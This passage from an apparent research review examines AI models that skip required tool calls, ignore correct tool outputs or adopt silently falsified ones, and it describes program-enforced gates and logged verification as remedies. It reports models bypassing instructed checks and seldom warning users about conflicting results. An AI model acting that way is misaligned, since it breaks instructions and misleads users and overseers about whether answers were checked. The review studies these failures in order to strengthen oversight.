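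The inserted sentence of doubt often changed the wrong decisions. On the Gandhi question, a Qwen3 model had already worked out that Gandhi died in 1948 and that Bonanza began in 1959, but after the insertion it requested a web search to confirm both dates. Only 42% of the changes were useful, meaning that the model switched to the tool on questions it had failed or away from it on questions it had solved. That is about two percentage points better than changing decisions at random.

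So inserting confidence does make models skip tools, but it is less certain that a model's own misjudgment causes most of its skips. In 17 of the 18 combinations, models without inserted confidence asked for help more often on questions they had failed, but the median difference was only 5.6 points. This is consistent with models having only a weak ability to identify questions they can't answer.

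The training explanation is plausible but has the least direct evidence. If developers reward only the final answer or the text of a response, following a procedure that leaves the text unchanged earns no extra reward. Consistent with this, Shin found that models complied in 97% of sessions when asked to record a reason for each decision, which makes a response look more thorough, and in 4% when asked to mask personal data first. But the two tasks differ in other ways, and Shin did not vary the reward.

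Shin also presents a theorem stating that such training inevitably produces a gap between promises and actions, but the argument shows only that the training doesn't favour models that follow the procedure. If the reward depends only on the text, models that ignore the procedure can earn the same reward as models that follow it. The training doesn't force models to ignore it either, and two of Shin's six models followed the explicit instruction in every session.

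Zeng and colleagues' training experiment is better evidence that rewards affect tool use, though the models in it called tools too often. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on models that skip required tools, in which a model is rewarded only if the log contains the required call.

### What skipping costs

Let $b$ be the bypass rate, $t$ the model's accuracy on tasks where it uses the tool and $r$ its accuracy on tasks where it doesn't. Its total accuracy is

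$$(1-b)\,t + b\,r.$$

For $b = 0.3$, $t = 0.94$ and $r = 0.40$, this gives

$$0.7 \times 0.94 + 0.3 \times 0.40 = 0.658 + 0.120 = 77.8\%.$$

With the tool on every task, the model would reach 94% if it used the tool equally well on the tasks it now skips. The bypassed tasks account for 18 of the 22.2 percentage points of wrong answers, or 81% of all errors. Every ten points of bypass cost 5.4 points of accuracy. To reach 90%, the bypass rate could be at most

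$$\frac{0.94 - 0.90}{0.94 - 0.40} \approx 7.4\%,$$

which is lower than any rate in Soni's table.

The formula is exact, but it is easy to put the wrong number in for $r$. It has to be the accuracy on the tasks that the model actually skips, which can differ a lot from its unaided accuracy on all tasks. A model that skips the tool only on easy problems loses little or nothing. With $t$ fixed at 94%, the total accuracy is:

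| Bypass rate | 40% right on skipped tasks | 70% | 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 91.3% | 92.8% | 94.3% |
| 12% | 87.5% | 91.1% | 94.6% |
| 30% | 77.8% | 86.8% | 95.5% |
| 60% | 61.6% | 79.6% | 97.0% |

Claude 4.6 belongs in the last column. In Choi and colleagues' test, it was right on 97.9% of the problems where it called a function and 99.5% of those where it did not. It called a function on 65.6% of the problems, so the formula gives $0.656 \times 97.9 + 0.344 \times 99.5 = 98.4\%$, which matches the measured accuracy. Claude may have called functions on the harder problems, so these figures don't show that calling a function made it less accurate.

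On research mathematics, skipping a tool lowers some models' solve rates more than others'. Snopov and Magai measured solve rates with and without SageMath. Based on their results, skipping SageMath on a random fifth of the problems would lower the solve rate by 1.5 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 5.6 for Qwen 3.7-Max.

Skipping a tool can help. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that models initially allowed to run code tried to force an answer by computation, ran into errors and timeouts, and generally did worse than without code, so code execution was switched off. *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026) likewise reports no benefit from Python in a task where a model has to come up with a mathematical concept that explains some data. On five of the prompts, Claude Fable 5.2 clearly found the concept in 9 of 25 runs without Python and in 3 of 25 with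 it, while GPT-6.2 Astra never found it either way. This is weak evidence that Python did harm, because the numbers are small and the models with Python had to read the data from a file instead of the prompt. The results do suggest that telling a model to compute helps little when the hard part is having the right idea.

All of this assumes that the user wants only a right answer. If the tool was meant to check the answer, skipping it does harm even when the answer is right. A model told to verify a proof in Lean may skip that step and still produce a correct proof, but the reader has no evidence that it is correct. The same applies to an exact computation that a paper cites as part of an argument.

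Keeping a log of tool calls limits the harm when a model skips them. In the example with 77.8% accuracy, answers with a recorded call are 94% likely to be right and the others only 40%, so someone with the log can send the others back. Without it, they can only treat every answer as 77.8% likely to be right.

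## Making sure the check is run and its result used

A check is certain to run only if the surrounding program runs it, and the program can then refuse any answer that fails. Developers can also ask for the check in the prompt or offer the model a checking tool, but both leave the decision to the model, and models often answer without a tool even when their instructions require one. Developers can force the model to take a second look before it submits, but it may not check anything during that extra turn. They can find skipped checks in a log, but only after the model has answered.

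When a tool is optional, models can fail to use it when it would help or use it when it wouldn't. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) gave models a calculator they could choose to use on school word problems with large numbers. GPT-5.5 and two other models skipped many calls that would have corrected a wrong answer. Llama 3.2 made calls on almost all the problems where the calculator was no help. Using the calculator corrected 10 of Llama's answers but made 219 of its right answers wrong.

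### One falsified result, four policies

Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026), in *When Tools Lie*, measured what happens when a tool silently returns a wrong result. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 solved 31 problems in arithmetic, algebra, calculus and number theory, with instructions to compute with tools instead of by hand. In half of the runs, a hidden program replaced one tool result with a wrong value. The researchers compared four policies:

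- No check. The model submits its answer.
- A mandatory second look. The program intercepts the first submission, asks the model to check its reasoning, tool use and answer, and has it submit again.
- An optional reviewer. The model may ask a fresh copy of itself to check a result. The copy sees the problem and the result but not the reasoning.
- An optional second method. The model may call a verifier that tests the result with a different operation, such as substituting a claimed root into the equation.

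With a falsified result, the models gave this many right answers:

| Policy | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No check | 72.4% (21 of 29) | 81.5% (22 of 27) |
| Mandatory second look | 100% (28 of 28) | 100% (27 of 27) |
| Optional reviewer | 79.3% (23 of 29) | 80.0% (20 of 25) |
| Optional second method | 79.3% (23 of 29) | 84.6% (22 of 26) |

When no result was falsified, accuracy was at least 96.6% under every policy.

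In one run, Haiku had to integrate $4x^2$ from 1 to 3. The answer is $104/3$, but the tool returned $156/5$. Haiku submitted $156/5$ under the no-check policy, again when it could have called the reviewer, and at first under the mandatory policy. When asked to look again under the mandatory policy, it checked the antiderivative $\frac43x^3$ by differentiating it, evaluated the antiderivative at both endpoints, and corrected the answer.

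The optional verifiers worked well, but the models seldom used them. The models called the reviewer in 7 of 54 runs and gave the right answer in all 7. They called the second-method verifier in 19 of 55 runs and were right in 18. Often they checked in some other way, such as by redoing the calculation. Counting every kind of check, the models checked in 91% of runs with a mandatory second look, 69% with the optional reviewer and 75% with the optional second method. When the reviewer was available, the models were right in all 37 runs that included a check of any kind and in 6 of the 17 that didn't.

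This suggests that the models' failure to check did more harm than any weakness in the verifiers. It is not proof, because a model may call a verifier mainly when the error is easy to see. The experiment had no condition in which the reviewer or the second method always ran, so it can't show which kind of check is best.

The researchers also qualify the 100% result. Each cell of the table has fewer than 30 runs, and even 55 right answers out of 55 are compatible with a failure rate of about 5%. Both models come from one company. The problems were easy enough to solve without tools, so a second look may help much less when a calculation needs a tool. The fault also disappeared on retry, so in 11 of the 55 runs with a mandatory second look, the model got the true value by repeating the call. A tool with a permanent bug would have returned the same wrong value again.

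When no results were falsified, the second look led each model to reject a correct tool result once in 31 runs, but this did not make any final answer worse.

### When the tool and the model disagree

After running a tool, a model can still ignore a correct output or use a wrong one.

Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, give an example of a model ignoring a correct output. The problem asks for the square of the smallest distance between the origin and the curve $y = \frac12x^2 - 9$. The squared distance at $x$ is

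$$x^2 + \left(\tfrac12x^2 - 9\right)^2 = \tfrac14(x^2-16)^2 + 17,$$

so the answer is 17. The model's Python code returned 17, but its own reasoning had produced 18, and it answered 18.

In one study, a language model audited more than 32,000 solutions by open models trained to use Python. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong solutions contained a conflict between the reasoning and the Python output, and in over half of these conflicts the model followed its own reasoning rather than the output. For each of the four models on each of the four problem sets, at least 15% of the errors were cases where the model ignored a correct output. The exact percentages depend on the auditing model's judgment, and none of the models tested had more than 32 billion parameters.

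Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, studied the opposite error. They gave 14 models 300 one-step calculations and told them to use a Python tool. A hidden program multiplied every number in the tool's output by a fixed factor, changing its size by 1% to 100% and, in half the problems, also reversing its sign. The models gave the falsified number as their answer in 35.5% of runs. The rate was almost as high, 33.5%, on problems that the same model usually solved without a tool. It ranged from 4.9% for Muse Glimmer 30B to 60.4% for GPT-5.4 nano.

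Models were less likely to adopt a wrong output when the error was easy to see. They adopted 14.7% of those with a reversed sign, compared with 56.3% of those with the right sign. Among wrong outputs with the right sign, they adopted 20.5% for addition and 64.4% for multiplication, probably because rough addition is enough to expose a wrong sum.

Noticing the error often didn't help. When two Qwen models adopted a falsified output, their reasoning had mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of cases and stated the correct value in 73% and 64%. Warnings to the user were also rare, appearing in only 4.2% of the answers that repeated falsified content across the Python tests and similar tests with web search.

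In one comparison, six models adopted 40.2% of the false numbers when the tool supplied them but only 1.8% when the user's message stated them. Part of the difference may come from models following instructions, since the prompt with the tool told them to use it to solve the problem.

The two studies do not contradict each other. Xu and colleagues tested fairly small models with a working tool, and their 15% is a share of wrong answers. Yang and colleagues falsified the tool's output, and their rates are shares of all runs. Together, the studies show why a blanket instruction is a poor remedy. Telling a model to always trust the tool would correct the answer of 18 above but make a broken tool more dangerous. Telling it to trust its own reasoning would reduce that danger but make errors like the 18 more likely.

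### Remedies inside the model

Xu and colleagues let the model's confidence in its code decide. Whenever the model calls Python, their program takes the highest probability that the model assigned to any candidate for each token of the code, and computes the geometric mean

$$C = (p_1p_2\cdots p_n)^{1/n}.$$

If $C$ is at least 0.96, the program inserts an instruction to trust the output into the model's reasoning. Otherwise it inserts an instruction to reconsider the code or the reasoning. For eight models, average accuracy on five sets of problems rose by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points. Thresholds between 0.93 and 0.98 worked about equally well, but much lower ones, which make the model trust every output, reduced accuracy.

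Averaging can hide a low-probability token in long code. If one of four tokens has probability 0.8 and the others have probability 1, then $C = 0.8^{1/4} \approx 0.946$, and the model would reconsider. With fifty tokens instead of four, $C$ rises to 0.996, and the model would trust the output. A more basic limit is that $C$ measures confidence in the code, not in the tool that runs it. In Yang and colleagues' tests, correct and confidently written code would have received a falsified output, and this method would have led the model to trust it.

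Yang and colleagues tried adding an instruction to the prompt, with these averages for six models:

| Added instruction | Falsified outputs adopted | Accuracy with correct outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40.2% | 99.8% |
| Compare the output with what you know or can derive | 31.2% | 100.0% |
| If there is a conflict, check in a different way | 30.4% | 99.9% |
| Report any conflict to the user | 38.6% | 99.9% |

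Asking for a different check removed about a quarter of the errors with no visible downside, so it is worth doing. But the effect varied a lot between models. GPT-5.4 nano's error rate fell from 60.4% to 31.3%, while Gemma 4 31B's stayed at about 20%.

Changing the models achieved less. The researchers tested additional training only with web search, where the largest reduction in adoption was 6.1 percentage points, and the same training lowered accuracy by 7.2 points when the search results were correct. They also tried activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal state as it generates text. For Qwen3-30B on the Python problems, mild steering lowered adoption from 58% to 45% and raised accuracy from 23% to 29%. At the strongest setting, the model got only 10% of the problems right even when the tool worked.

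Errors are easier to handle when the tool reports them. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) cites a study in which training raised the rate of recovery from execution errors from 24% to 90%, and finds that silent failures are the hardest to detect. Sun, Min and colleagues had studied silent failures earlier, in *Tools Fail* (2024), by giving models a broken calculator that reported no errors.

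A program can sometimes expose a silent fault by adding a calculation with a known answer to each call. In Yang and colleagues' tests, if the code had also printed $2+2$, the result would have come back as something like 4.4, because the hidden program scaled every number. A wrong answer is a clear sign of a fault, but a real bug may not affect the test calculation, so passing it proves little.

### Checks run by the surrounding program

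The best measurements of enforced checks come from airline customer service. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) used a benchmark in which a model changes and cancels bookings. The model has the airline's rules in its prompt, but the booking system carries out any well-formed request, even one the rules forbid. Without enforced checks, or gates, 78% of the failures produced no error message.

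Small programs, called gates, sat between the model and the booking system. A gate reads the model's proposed request and the database, then allows the request or rejects it with a reason. Four gates raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs. Repeating the experiment with new random seeds and three times as many runs gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6% in an experiment that nobody has repeated. These tasks test whether a model follows an airline's policy, so the percentages don't measure how much a similar gate would help with mathematical proofs.

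The details are still useful to anyone who builds a mathematical gate. Almost the whole gain came from the gate for cancellations, which blocked 161 requests, all correctly. The gate for baggage blocked 42 requests, 40 of them wrongly. Because a faulty gate can block valid requests, somebody has to audit what it rejects. Rejecting a request also doesn't fix it. On one task, the model kept running into the same gate and failed all five runs.

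If a gate crashed, the program let the request through. In mathematics, a crashed gate should block the request, since otherwise a crash or timeout in Lean would count as an accepted proof. The researchers didn't test a firmer prompt, so it is unclear how much of the gain one would have produced.

A judge model can do a gate's job, but it takes more computation and time. On similar airline tasks, *NOMOS* (2026) reports success rates of 47.6% with gates and 47.2% with a judge model. The judge needed 347 model calls over 250 runs, and the runs took 74% longer. With a weaker judge, 16% of tasks were solved in all five attempts, compared with 32% with gates.

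In mathematics, some of these gates are very simple. *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (2026) describes a program that takes only the proof from a model's response and attaches it to the original formal statement, so any change the model made to the theorem never reaches Lean.

*Magenta* (Leang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem-solving system built around a required Lean check. One model solves the problem in prose, another writes the answer as a Lean statement, and a third tries to prove it. The system then runs Lean with SafeVerify, which rejects altered statements, `sorry` and new axioms. If the attempt fails, a judge model decides whether the mathematics or the Lean code is at fault. It sends the problem back to be solved again if the mathematics is wrong, or has only the Lean proof repaired if the code is wrong. In one case, a failed proof led the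 solver to correct $\pi^7$ to $\pi^6$.

Magenta answered all 93 problems from three recent competitions correctly with each of four solver models. On their own, the same solvers averaged 8.6 to 25.8 percentage points lower. Leang and colleagues call the result a "soft certificate" because a judge model decides whether the Lean statement matches the question.

Zou and colleagues' AMTFV also requires a verification pass. When the model finishes writing a request for a calculation, the program interrupts it, runs the calculation and inserts the output before the model can continue, so the model cannot make up the output. The program logs the request, the tool, the exact input and the result. But the process stops after a fixed number of rounds, even if no answer has passed verification. A program that returns an answer at that point should label it as unchecked.

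A model can still fail to include a checked result in its final answer. *RePro* (2026), which rewrites benchmark problems and proves their answers in Lean, has a model extract each answer only by copying text from the verified proof. The model may not compute or simplify anything, and must return "unknown" if the answer isn't there. A program could enforce the copying rule by comparing the extracted text with the proof.

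Finally, the program has to distinguish a wrong answer from a broken checker. *Bounded Loops* (2026) treats these as separate outcomes because they need different responses. A model can revise a wrong answer, but if Lean has run out of memory, asking for a new proof wastes effort and may replace a correct proof with a wrong one.

### One claim from statement to report

Suppose a model claims that

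$$\int_0^1 \frac{x^4(1-x)^4}{1+x^2}\,dx = \frac{22}{7} - \pi.$$

Since the integrand is positive between 0 and 1, the claim would also imply that $22/7$ is larger than $\pi$. Before checking starts, the program stores the statement with its interpretation: $x$ is real, the equality is exact, and $\pi$ is not a rounded decimal. The model cannot edit this copy.

The program then requires a certificate, in this case an antiderivative. The model supplies

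$$F(x) = \frac{x^7}{7} - \frac{2x^6}{3} + x^5 - \frac{4x^3}{3} + 4x - 4\arctan x.$$

The program itself calls SymPy, taking the integrand $f$ from the stored statement and only $F$ from the model. It logs each input and output in full, with the software version. If the claim is right and SymPy works, the log contains these entries:

| Input | Output |
| --- | --- |
| $F'(x) - f(x)$, simplified | $0$ |
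| $F(1) - F(0) - (\frac{22}{7} - \pi)$, simplified | $0$ |
| The first test again, with $5\arctan x$ in place of $4\arctan x$ | $-\frac{1}{1+x^2}$ |

The last entry is a control with a planted error. If it were 0, the program would stop and report that the checker is broken. If the control is right but another output is clearly non-zero at some test point, the program returns that output to the model for revision. If SymPy times out or cannot simplify an expression, the program records "no verdict" and does not label the result "checked". Here both differences are 0, and $F$ has no jumps between 0 and 1, so subtracting its endpoint values gives the integral.

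The second method should not use $F$, because then it could repeat the same mistake. A separate program can integrate $f$ numerically, starting from the stored statement. A pocket calculator is enough for a rough test, since the trapezoidal rule with eight strips gives 0.0012646, and $22/7 - \pi$ is 0.0012645 to seven decimal places. For a claim with a Lean proof, the second method could be to check the proof with an independent kernel. If the two methods disagreed, the program would withhold the answer until someone found the fault.

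A sceptical reader can also confirm the certificate without software by multiplying out

$$x^4(1-x)^4 = (1+x^2)(x^6 - 4x^5 + 5x^4 - 4x^2 + 4) - 4.$$

Dividing both sides by $1+x^2$ gives $F'(x)$ on the right.

The program copies the result into the report from the stored statement, so the model cannot retype it wrongly. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) proposes a similar report for software tasks, listing the checks, the source of the evidence and what remains unresolved. The report should not rely on the model's own confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that a small model trained to use Python still gave an average confidence of 87–89% on competition problems it had got wrong, compared with about 97% without the tool.

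For this claim, the report could read:

> The result is proved, because the derivative of $F$ equals the integrand and $F(1) - F(0) = 22/7 - \pi$. SymPy confirmed both equations exactly, and a control with a planted error failed as expected. A separate numerical integration agrees to within $10^{-7}$. Nobody has checked the result in a proof assistant.

If the model had supplied no antiderivative and only the numerical integration had run, the first word would have to be "Unproved", followed by the size of the remaining difference.
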